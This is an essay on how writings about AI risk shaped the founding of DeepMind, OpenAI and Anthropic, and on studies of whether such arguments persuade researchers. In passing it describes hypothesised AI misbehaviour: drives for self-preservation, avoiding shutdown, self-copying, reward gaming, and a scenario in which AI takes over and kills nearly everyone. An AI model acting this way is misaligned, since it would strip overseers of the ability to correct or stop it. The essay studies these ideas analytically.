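People connected with these writings also helped DeepMind raise money. The Singularity Institute held an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. According to an unattributed account on LittleSis, a database about powerful people, Hassabis met the investor Peter Thiel there and won his backing. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* archive lists a 2009 panel with Thiel and Yudkowsky and a lecture by Legg at the following summit, which fits the account but doesn't confirm the meeting. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has said Yudkowsky's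 essays drew him to the subject, invested later. In *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, a commenter who appears to be Tallinn says his fund joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company.

### *Superintelligence* and the founding of OpenAI

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) became a New York Times bestseller. It combined instrumental convergence with Good's intelligence explosion, and warned that learning to control a superintelligent machine could take longer than learning to build one. Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter that August and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Bill Gates also recommended it.

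Musk's worry must have started before the book came out, because he had tried to buy DeepMind months earlier, at the beginning of 2014, allegedly to safeguard it for humanity. He gives a different account of OpenAI's origins. In the 2026 trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, he testified that the company essentially came out of a discussion with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "specieist" for caring more about humanity's survival than AI's (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

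Sam Altman had read *Superintelligence* by February 2015. In a blog post that month, he called it the best thing he had seen on superhuman machine intelligence, which he described as probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May he wrote to Musk, in an email reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and had decided "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, someone other than Google should do it first, and he proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI". In another early email, indexed by The Tech Emails Files, he described the mission as creating "the first general AI" and using it for "individual empowerment".

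The blog post and the emails are good evidence that the book helped shape OpenAI, but they also suggest a second motive, fear of who would control AI. Musk wrote in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad if its "one mind to rule the world philosophy" won, according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. Someone can fear Google or Hassabis controlling AI without believing that AI could kill everyone. Either fear was a reason to start a rival laboratory in 2015, so the decision alone doesn't show which one mattered more.

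Witnesses at the trial added recollections to these records. Musk testified that he had long had "extreme concerns" about AI. Wang (2026) reports in *Musk v. Altman live updates* that the judge remarked, outside the jury's hearing, that he was nevertheless building a company "in the exact same space". Shivon Zilis, an early adviser to OpenAI who later joined its board, testified that she first read Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* at 13 and finished it 10 to 15 times in all, and that it had influenced what she wanted to do in life. Witnesses in a lawsuit have good reason to choose their memories carefully, although Zilis gained little by mentioning Kurzweil. The judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, but the case concerned OpenAI's charitable mission, so its outcome is not evidence of how the founders came to fear AI.

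In February 2023 Altman posted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funded and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was recalling past events, and perhaps partly taking a jab at a critic, but the other accounts agree with what he said about DeepMind.

This would be an odd legacy for Yudkowsky, who wants all such work to stop. The same writings could have this effect because they claim both that superintelligence is possible and would be immensely powerful, and that it would be very hard to control. Readers who accept both claims may conclude that nobody should build it. But if they also believe, as Altman did, that someone will build it regardless, they have a reason to build it first and try to be careful.

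The effect of *Superintelligence* on the opinions of ordinary AI researchers is harder to establish. In 2009 the field's main professional society convened a panel at Asilomar in California, and most of the panellists were sceptical of an intelligence explosion. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who helped organise it, summed up the mood for Khatchadourian: "This is interesting, but it's all academic". In January 2015 a conference in Puerto Rico brought researchers together with Bostrom and others worried about AI, and many prominent researchers signed an open letter calling for more work on making AI "robust and beneficial". The book came out between the two meetings, but so did a run of startling results from deep learning, the method behind most modern AI. Russell told Khatchadourian that nearly all his contemporaries were seeing progress they hadn't expected. The letter's request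 was also so modest that a researcher could sign it without fearing extinction.

### Anthropic and effective altruism

A group of OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic in 2021, and some of them had been thinking about AI risk for years. Altman had thanked Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, for reading drafts of the 2015 blog posts. In 2016 Amodei and another future co-founder, Chris Olah, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with four colleagues. They cited *Superintelligence* but wrote that researchers could discuss AI accidents without invoking the book's extreme scenarios. They used more ordinary examples, such as a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because it hasn't been told not to. The paper shows that they knew Bostrom's argument and kept some distance from it in public, at least when writing for other machine learning researchers.

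Their relationship with effective altruism is less clear. Time magazine found deep EA ties among Anthropic's early staff and funders, but neither Dario Amodei nor his sister Daniela, the company's president, has identified as an effective altruist, according to Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she was no expert on effective altruism and didn't identify with the term. She is almost certainly familiar with the movement, since she is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the EA-linked funder Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in 2025.

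Anthropic's founders have well-documented ties to effective altruism (EA). These ties make it very likely that the founders knew EA arguments about AI, but they don't establish that the founders' concern came from those arguments. People may have friends, colleagues and investors in the movement and have reached their views without it. People may also share the movement's views but reject its name, particularly after the fraud conviction of Sam Bankman-Fried, its best-known donor, made the name an embarrassment.

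Anthropic's public case for building advanced AI resembles Altman's email. The company argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the front than to leave it to others.

### Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio

Hinton's and Bengio's views are harder to explain, because they had spent decades building the technology and did not come out of the transhumanist or rationalist communities. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. In 2023 both said publicly that they had changed their minds about the danger.

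Hinton's earlier views are on record from 2015, when Khatchadourian overheard him talking to Bostrom at the Royal Society in London. Hinton expected human-level AI "no sooner than 2070" and worried mainly that governments would use it to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he did the research, he replied that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Asked whether people could control such an AI, he compared this to a child trying to control its parents and said less intelligent things did not have a good track record of controlling more intelligent ones.

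He made almost the same argument after leaving Google in May 2023, when he told CNN that there were very few examples of a more intelligent thing being controlled by a less intelligent one. But he now expected AI to surpass human intelligence sooner. "I thought it was 30 to 50 years or even longer away," he told the New York Times, and said he obviously no longer thought so. Days later he estimated 5 to 20 years, without much confidence.

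He said that the systems themselves had influenced him. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, knew far more than any person although it had perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a human brain, and he concluded that it might have a better way of learning. He also pointed out that identical copies of a digital model can each learn something different and share it at once, which people can't do. He had accepted at least eight years earlier that people might not be able to control a smarter machine, so that argument can't by itself explain why he spoke out in 2023. But it does explain why progress alarmed him, since someone who thought such a machine would be easy to control would have seen a model like GPT-4 as simply good news.

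Bengio seems to have needed both the systems and further reading, though he already knew one of the main texts. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell argued that AI researchers make a basic mistake by giving machines fixed objectives, because a machine will pursue a badly chosen objective whatever people want. He proposed machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from how they behave. Such a machine would have a reason to let people switch it off, because their attempt to do so would suggest that it was making a mistake. On the book's jacket, Bengio recommended it as essential reading for anyone who cares about the future. Judea Pearl, another Turing Award winner, wrote that it had made him "a convert" to Russell's concerns, which is a direct report of persuasion even allowing for the exaggeration common in jacket endorsements.

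Bengio didn't begin warning the public about losing control of AI until 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. That July he told the US Senate that he and other leading researchers had thought human-level AI was "decades or even centuries away" and now believed it could come within a few years or decades. In a blog post the following month, he wrote that he had started reading more about AI safety and had realised that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. By his account, the new systems led him back to the arguments about AI risk, and he came to fear the systems because of those arguments.

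Both men gave these explanations within months of changing their minds, so their accounts are more reliable than most of the recollections in this history. But LeCun, who had the same training and could use the same chatbots, continued to dismiss the danger, largely because he thought language models were a poor route to human-level AI.

### Three later texts

Writers have since aimed at larger audiences. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness* online in June 2024. He extended trends in computing power and algorithms and concluded that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible", and that AI could then automate AI research and soon produce superintelligence. He took the risk of losing control seriously, but he mainly recommended that the United States secure its laboratories against spies and stay ahead of China with a government-led project.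 The essay reached investors as well as researchers, and Aschenbrenner later started a hedge fund based on its forecasts.

Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI too, because he had lost confidence that it would handle AGI responsibly. In April 2025, he and four co-authors, including the blogger Scott Alexander, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In one ending the companies race on and AI eventually kills nearly everyone, while in the other they slow down and keep control. US Vice President JD Vance said in May that he had read it. Bengio recommended it as well, but he had changed his mind two years earlier, so his praise isn't evidence that the scenario persuades people.

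Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and it became a New York Times bestseller. They argue that developers train modern AI systems rather than designing them piece by piece, and so cannot choose the goals those systems end up with. They conclude that a superintelligence made with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and that governments should agree to ban its development and use force if necessary to uphold the ban.

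Even researchers who worried about AI disagreed about the book. Selman, who had described his colleagues' lack of concern at Asilomar, endorsed it. Buck Shlegeris, who runs a research group that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, liked much of it but rejected its near-certainty of doom. William MacAskill, who also thinks that AI poses an existential risk, objected that the book treats imperfect alignment as bound to be catastrophic and relies on a sudden leap from today's systems to superintelligence. If AI improves more gradually, he argued, people will have chances to learn from failures they survive.

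## Does reading about the risk change researchers' minds?

Researchers who know more about AI risk tend to worry about it more. Grace and colleagues report that respondents who had thought a lot about whether AI could cause human extinction gave it a median chance of 9%, while those who had thought little about it gave 5%. Field found a similar pattern.

This pattern could mean that the arguments convince whoever studies them, as people who find them convincing may conclude, but it would also appear if the arguments had never changed anyone's mind.

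### Persuasion, selection and deference

Persuasion is a change of belief caused by an argument or text. If persuasion explains the pattern, researchers randomly assigned to read a good text on AI risk should become more worried than those assigned an article about something else. The effect should last more than a few minutes and shouldn't depend much on whose name is on the text.

Selection happens when people who already lean towards a belief choose texts, jobs and company that fit it. If selection alone explains the link between reading about the risk and worrying about it, giving a text to randomly chosen researchers would barely change their views, and following researchers for several years would show that the worry came before the reading.

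Deference means holding a belief because trusted others hold it, without checking the argument. Researchers who defer would change their views when people they respect do, even without a new argument. Some of those worried about AI would also struggle to explain why it is dangerous.

Selection alone can produce a large gap between readers and non-readers, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 researchers are already worried about AI, and that half of them read the literature, as do a tenth of the other 800. Of the 180 readers, 100 (56%) are worried, compared with 100 (12%) of the 820 non-readers. Readers are more than four times as likely to be worried, even though reading changed nobody's mind.

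Persuasion can produce the same figures. Suppose only 122 of the 1,000 are worried at the start and 180 people come across the literature by chance. About 22 of those readers would have been worried anyway. If the literature convinces 78 of the other 158, the readers again include 100 worried people.

| | Number | Worried before reading | Worried after reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selection only: readers | 180 | 100 | 100 (56%) |
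| Selection only: non-readers | 820 | 100 | 100 (12%) |
| Persuasion only: readers | 180 | 22 | 100 (56%) |
| Persuasion only: non-readers | 820 | 100 | 100 (12%) |

Anyone who surveys researchers just once sees only the last column, which is the same in both cases.

Deference could produce it too, if worried friends pass on both their worry and their reading list. Equally, a researcher may be unworried mainly because everyone else in the laboratory is. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that most machine learning researchers have no firm belief that things will go well, only an implicit sense that this is the default. That view is convenient for someone who thinks the arguments are good, since it suggests that few people have considered and rejected them. But if it is correct, many researchers have no settled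 opinion to overturn and should be fairly easy to persuade.

### Field's survey and its reading experiment

In a 2025 survey, Severin Field measured what experts knew and also gave them something to read. Field invited 1,090 people, and 111 answered. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Field also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and the AI safety researchers at ERA, a fellowship programme in Cambridge.

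About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. These percentages fit 86 answers better than 111, so there were probably only eight safety researchers, most of them from ERA. Field carried out the survey as an ERA fellow, with money from the fellowship. Some of the most worried and best-read people were therefore in the sample because they belonged to Field's own programme, though that doesn't make the answers wrong.

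Field identified the two outlooks, AI as a "controllable tool" and AI as an "uncontrollable agent", from how far people agreed with nine statements. The tool view combines the beliefs that future AIs will have no goals of their own (37% agreed), that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly (35%) and that people overstate catastrophic risks (43%). The agent view combines the beliefs that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control (51%) and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (77%). People with the tool view generally wanted AGI sooner.

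The labels describe which statements people tend to agree with together, and many people held a mixture of views from both groups. The share who thought the risks were overstated and the share who thought researchers should be concerned add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both statements.

Several safety ideas were unfamiliar. 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors, and 77% for coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if we were wiser and better informed.

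The mismatched 21% in Field's abstract is the share who said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. More than 37% must have heard of it, because the 63% includes people who had.

Field calls the gap in knowledge striking. However, 43% of the same experts were just as unfamiliar with empirical risk minimisation and 41% with Markov random fields, both ordinary topics in machine learning courses. Specialists often don't know the vocabulary of a neighbouring specialism. They may also know an idea under another name or work it out for themselves. For example, about half of the experts expected AIs to develop drives for self-preservation, although most barely knew the term for the argument that predicts this.

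Familiarity and worry were modestly correlated. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. The difference looks larger for the statement that we can always turn AI off. Of the people who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed, compared with 41% of the rest. But the first group contained only about 25 people and probably included most of the safety researchers, who nearly all rejected the statement. Without the safety researchers, the 15% would rise to a little over 20%. Recruiting ERA fellows therefore explains some of the gap, though probably not all of it.

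Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the literature than from disagreeing with it. The second half of the survey gave this idea a small test. A computer assigned each respondent one of four short passages, which took less than five minutes to read:

- Stuart Russell's "Myths and Moonshine", a summary of the worries about alignment
- Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a well-known warning that is mostly about other technologies
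- an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*
- a WIRED article about blocking malicious uses of AI, which mentions neither AGI nor existential risk

Respondents then rated the nine statements again. The groups hardly differed, and because the readings were assigned at random, selection can't explain what difference there was. On average, people became slightly more worried, but the change was too small to rule out chance. Even Aschenbrenner's dramatic scenario and the WIRED article had similar effects. Readers found Russell's passage the most plausible, while some of the others annoyed them. One respondent complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another that nobody with a scientific brain would extend a trend from a few data points.

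This is evidence against the idea that a short text converts sceptical researchers in large numbers, but very weak evidence against smaller effects. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per passage. Judging by the spread of the answers, Field had a good chance of detecting an effect only if a passage moved its readers between two thirds of a point and a full point further than the WIRED article did, on a five-point scale. A full point is the distance between "neutral" and "agree", which is a large change to expect from five minutes' reading. The experiment also doesn't really test whether researchers would worry more if they came to know the literature, since that takes longer than five minutes.

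### Longer conversations and better texts

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Nearly all of them had submitted papers to one of two leading machine learning conferences. Gates presented two arguments: that highly intelligent systems will not do exactly what their designers intended, and that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from shutting them off. The researchers were fairly evenly split on both.

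Five or six months later, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. Thirty people had said at some point in their interviews that AGI would never arrive, but nine of them also estimated when it might.

These results look much more like persuasion than Field's. An hour with someone who can answer objections may work better than a page of text. But a "lasting effect" could be anything from a new fear to a firmer belief that the fear is silly. The researchers also reported it to the person who had argued with them. Gates had no comparison group either, and several months of AI news had passed in the meantime.

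Selection bias was probably a smaller problem here than in most studies of this kind. The invitation described a study of how active researchers see AI and the future of the field, and Gates deliberately did not mention AI safety, so people are unlikely to have replied because they already feared extinction. However, Gates thought the very low response rate had favoured friendly people, who may be more willing to say that a conversation influenced them.

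Gates and Collin Burns then studied which texts might persuade researchers. For *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022), they gave 28 randomly chosen conference authors introductory readings on AI safety and asked them, among other things, how much they liked and agreed with each. Gates reports that the researchers preferred texts written for a machine learning audience, which were usually by machine learning researchers and were more technical and less philosophical.

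That is useful advice for anyone writing such a text, but researchers can like a text without changing their minds. The unpopular readings included essays by Joe Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra, which were probably the most direct about catastrophe. Researchers may have preferred the others partly because they made weaker claims. And a researcher who trusts a text because a fellow specialist wrote it may be deferring to the author as much as following the argument. Similarly, Russell's passage in Field's experiment had both a famous author and a clear argument, so either could explain its higher rating.

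### Months of organised argument

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that gave participants far more time to persuade one another. Specialists on various threats to humanity and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, estimated the chance of catastrophe from AI and other causes. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the participants had incentives to share their best arguments and discussed them for four months. The specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run, and neither group substantially changed the other's views.

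Karger and colleagues suspect that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, particularly about distant events, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. They point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, and overestimated how high other people's forecasts would be. The pattern of extreme forecasts is weak evidence, because someone who sincerely thinks the danger begins when machines surpass people, and that this is decades away, would make the same forecasts. The overestimates are stronger evidence, because they suggest that the believers misjudged how widely others shared their view.

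The blogger Scott Alexander offered another explanation. Many participants had never really encountered the arguments about AI before, and a couple of months of discussion that also covered a dozen other questions might not have been enough for even a smart person to absorb them.

The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an eight-week debate on AI alone, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The debate brought together 11 sceptics and 11 worried participants. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists. The worried participants were all specialists, recommended by people in effective altruism and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Both groups read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds. The typical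 sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31.

The sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's fell from 25% to 20%, though not only because of the arguments. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4.

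Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so the disagreement doesn't seem to have come from misunderstanding. They also agreed on some important points, including that AI was about 90% likely to outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the worried group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning, while the worried group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived on most continents.

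One of the questions most likely to narrow the disagreement was whether an outside evaluator would find, by 2030, that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. But Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant. The sceptics said real demonstrations would change their minds more than theory would. Similarly, Hinton and Bengio went public with their worries only after they saw what the new systems could do.

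For both groups, one of the most informative things to learn would have been whether their own peers had changed their minds about AI risk. A sceptic who heard in 2030 that most fellow sceptics had become worried would expect to become more worried too. This could be conformity, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants would take their peers' change of mind as a sign that surprising new evidence had come to light. In either case, participants would be deferring to their peers to some extent, because their views would shift before they had examined the evidence for themselves.

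A peer-reviewed version appeared in the journal Risk Analysis as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025). The debate is good evidence that even a great deal of argument won't necessarily bring committed people's views closer together. It is weaker evidence about ordinary AI researchers. The organisers chose participants for their strong disagreement, which excluded undecided people, who are presumably the easiest to persuade. Most of the sceptics were also professional-grade forecasters who didn't work on AI.

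### Newer experiments on the public

Nobody seems to have repeated Field's reading experiment on AI researchers, but two teams ran related studies on other people in 2026. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes how Americans see it, and found that it made little or no difference. To check that a single reading session could change anyone's views, they gave one group excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms from AI.

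This "Doomsday" reading had a substantial effect on the 97 people who passed a comprehension test, the only participants whose answers counted. But they answered straight after reading, and the questions covered topics such as losing control of AI and its overall effect on society, not the probability of extinction. One of the excerpts warned that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons, which is alarming but offers little argument. So laypeople can change their stated views without following the reasoning about goals and power that the AI safety literature relies on.

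The difference from Field's result could have several explanations. Hou and colleagues used more reading material and a group about four times as large as each of Field's. Researchers may also be harder to persuade than the public, either because they have thought about AI more or because they have more invested in it.

The second team surveyed the audience at the Harvard event on AI risk before and after the event. Nate Soares, the co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes, and then the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him and raised objections for about 35 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the mean estimated probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9% among the 89 people who answered both times.

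Newcomers were the most likely to change their estimates. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the 32 who had heard a great deal, seven raised theirs and one lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

This is what one would expect if the arguments persuade people on first hearing and add little after that. It is also what one would expect if attendees felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, especially those with no firm view of their own. The study had no comparison group, and Soares and Kestin wrote it themselves. People who knew little about the subject arrived about as worried as those who knew a lot, which suggests that the event drew people who were already worried. Something other than the literature must have worried many of the newcomers enough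 to come, although the event's title would have put off newcomers who thought the idea absurd.

Field's figures on familiarity suggest that many AI researchers are also new to AI risk. If they respond as the Harvard audience did, a well-made text or talk could still change quite a few researchers' minds. Field's data are too limited to show whether they respond that way.

### Asking people how they got involved

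Another approach is to ask people who already work on AI risk what led them there. Open Philanthropy did this in 2020 through an invitation-only survey of 217 people, most of them involved or interested in protecting the long-term future (Rose, *Introduction & Takeaways*). When respondents divided credit among the most important influences on their work, about 40% went to organisations, 30% to particular people they had dealt with, 15% to books, blog posts and other content, and 10% to local groups and discussion platforms.

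Respondents gave conversations and other direct contact roughly twice as much credit as everything they had read. About 36% of them had first come across the ideas with help from someone they knew. Still, the works of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Peter Singer each got about as much credit as whole organisations.

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) ran a similar survey in 2023. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) reports that 329 people listed the four most important influences on their careers. A quarter named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, 11% named Yudkowsky's writing, and 4% named Bostrom's. Bergal warns that the sample was assembled ad hoc, partly through organisations that recruit people into the field, and that respondents knew a funder of those organisations was asking.

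The stories Bergal collected tend to mix all three explanations. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, received a copy of *Superintelligence* in his first week at university. When Bergal asked what had mattered most early on, he named people he looked up to who already took AI safety seriously. Adam Kaufman, of Redwood Research, had thought from an early age that superintelligence would be frightening, but hadn't expected it in his lifetime. He then joined a reading group at Harvard and became more worried as language models improved. He said that being around smart people who were convinced of the problem was "probably necessary" for him to consider working on it. Kaufman's early leaning looks like selection, and the effect of the models looks like a response to evidence. The group's influence could be persuasion or deference, and he may not know which.

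Even when carefully collected, these stories can't show how persuasive a text is, because they come only from people who joined the field. Suppose 100 people in the field say in a survey that a certain book brought them in. The result would be the same whether the book persuaded half of its 200 readers or one in 2,000 of its 200,000 readers. Some of the 100 would also have joined anyway, through another book or a friend.

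The surveys also leave out people whom the book put off. If a text won over five readers in a hundred and made another twenty think the subject was ridiculous, it would still look like a success, because only the five would get the questionnaire. Rose acknowledges that the 2020 survey mainly covers success stories. Even respondents who stayed reported bad experiences more often with rationalist organisations and writing than with others. Both surveys also asked about careers, and someone can believe that AI might kill everyone long before taking a job to prevent it, or without ever taking one.

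### A study that could separate the explanations

A better study would combine Field's random assignment with the larger sample of the AI Impacts survey. The organisers would invite machine learning researchers without mentioning extinction, record what they believe and what they have already read, and assign them at random to four groups. One group would read a careful argument for the risk without the author's name. Another would learn that researchers they respect are worried, but not why. A third would get both, and the fourth would read an unrelated article of the same length.

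It would be persuasion if the anonymous argument raised people's estimates more than the unrelated article did, and deference if news about respected colleagues raised them without any argument. To measure selection, the organisers could offer everyone further reading and see whether those who took it had been more worried from the start. They should pay participants to read for a few hours instead of five minutes, test whether they understood the argument, and ask for their estimates again a year later.

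The study would need about 1,600 people, in four groups of 400. By a common rule of thumb, groups of that size are enough to detect a shift of a fifth of a standard deviation, or roughly a quarter of a point on Field's scale. Recruiting that many should be possible, since 2,778 people took part in the AI Impacts survey in 2023, but some of the study's participants would drop out before the end.

The experiment would probably underestimate deference, because most researchers already know that Hinton is worried, and reading a sentence about respected colleagues is very different from working beside them for years. A study that followed new doctoral students from their first term would help. By regularly recording what the students read, whom they worked with and how much risk they saw, it could at least show which changed first.

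## How the AI safety community formed and sustains itself

People who work on AI risk tend to credit organisations and colleagues, more than anything they read, for bringing them into the field. Most of those organisations are young. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) described AI safety as a nascent research community that had no conference of its own and held its workshops at the main AI conferences. The community now has its own donors, fellowships and career advisers, and some of its members live with, date and work with one another.

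### What would make it an epistemic community

The political scientist Peter Haas wanted to explain how governments manage to cooperate on technical problems, such as damage to the ozone layer, that few politicians understand. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on the question, argued that uncertain officials turn to networks of specialists, who then influence what officials think the problem is and which policies they consider. Haas called such a network an epistemic community. Its members have recognised expertise in a subject that matters to policy, and they share:

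1. values that give them a reason to act
2. beliefs about what causes the problem, and so about which policies would help
3. standards for judging what counts as knowledge
4. a common policy enterprise, meaning a set of practices directed at the problem

Members of an interest group may share values without agreeing on causes, and members of a profession may share methods but not goals. Economists as a whole are therefore not an epistemic community, though Keynesians might be. Haas also proposed a behavioural test: if evidence undermined their causal beliefs, members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate, while an interest group would carry on. In disputes over whaling, the whale biologists were an epistemic community, but the industry's managers and the environmental campaigners were not. Cross (2013) points out in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years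 Later* that later research mostly applied the idea to groups of scientists. Haas never required members to be scientists.

A group can qualify more easily as an epistemic culture. It needs its own way of producing and checking knowledge, but its members don't have to agree on policy or have any standing with governments. The term comes from the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina, and Kruse and Silvast's *Alignment Work and Epistemic Cultures* (which uses "alignment" in a sense unrelated to AI) quotes her definition, "cultures that create and warrant knowledge". Knorr Cetina's *Epistemic cultures* compared high-energy physics with molecular biology and found that they differed in what they counted as empirical, in how researchers related to the things they studied, and in how researchers related to one another.

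Particle physics is also an epistemic culture, so calling AI safety one is not a criticism. Different practices would have produced different knowledge, which is the useful part of the idea. For example, safety researchers often attack a model to see whether it can be made to fail catastrophically, while ethics researchers audit deployed systems for bias. Each group finds problems that the other's methods would probably miss.

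### Four activities that recruit and produce knowledge

The main study of the community is *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues, in the journal First Monday. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes it as an ethnography of forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. Ahmed and colleagues argue that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "AI safety epistemic community". Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where they worked, lists the four activities they analysed: online community-building (web forums and career advice), AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions.

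Their article opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows debates on a forum and takes a job building language models. In the evenings the student reads safety papers on the same forum. Eventually the student notices that one community has shaped most of these decisions and is also influencing governments and the press.

LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, are used both to publish research and to select researchers. A newcomer can post an idea on LessWrong and get detailed criticism far sooner than from a journal. To join the Alignment Forum, though, authors must first gain "significant trust" from existing members, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. A job in alignment is not enough, but one way to earn that trust is to post a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong.

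80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, tells people which problems are most pressing, and its interviews with researchers who work on them also show listeners whose work to admire. *AI Safety Undervalues Founders* criticises the 80,000 Hours podcast for favouring researchers over people who start organisations. The post links this to a wider culture that rewards rigour and "lone genius" technical work more than managing people or building companies. If that is right, the community selects for a particular kind of person as well as a particular belief.

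Forecasting also builds reputations within the community. Peter Wildeford, a leader at two organisations linked to effective altruism, finished first out of 2,975 participants in a recent contest run by Metaculus and Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. Alexander announced the result in *Open Thread 419* and wrote that he often relied on Wildeford's geopolitical opinions and that readers should probably do so too. A good record is a sensible reason to trust someone about next year's events, but a much weaker reason to trust them about extinction, because nobody can build up a record of correct forecasts about that. Forecasts can also draw people into the community, since someone who expects human-level AI in three years has a reason to change jobs now.

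Research papers bring newcomers into the field by giving them problems to work on. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned a broad fear into five technical problems, including how to stop a system from gaming its reward and how to supervise it when people can't check everything it does. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace much of today's technical agenda to that list. A student can write a paper on one of these problems without having a view on extinction.

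Prize competitions pay people outside the field to try its problems, and the organisers learn who is good at them. Prizes can also pay for criticism of the field's views. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who substantially changed its views on AI, including its estimate of the risk. The fund collapsed before it could award anything. The offer is some evidence that the community doesn't only reward agreement, although the fund itself would have judged whether an argument had changed its views.

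Other fields also recruit people through research. A chemistry department, for example, trains students by giving them research to do and then hires some of them. A field would be unusual if mostly the same people recruited, paid and reviewed newcomers, with few outsiders to catch their mistakes. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* draws this worry about AI safety from Ahmed and colleagues, who note that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation. But they chose not to examine other communities in depth, so their study can't show that AI safety relies on trust more than, say, AI ethics does.

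Their definition is also looser than Haas's, which made the term famous. They require clearly defined shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge, but not recognised expertise or agreement about causes.

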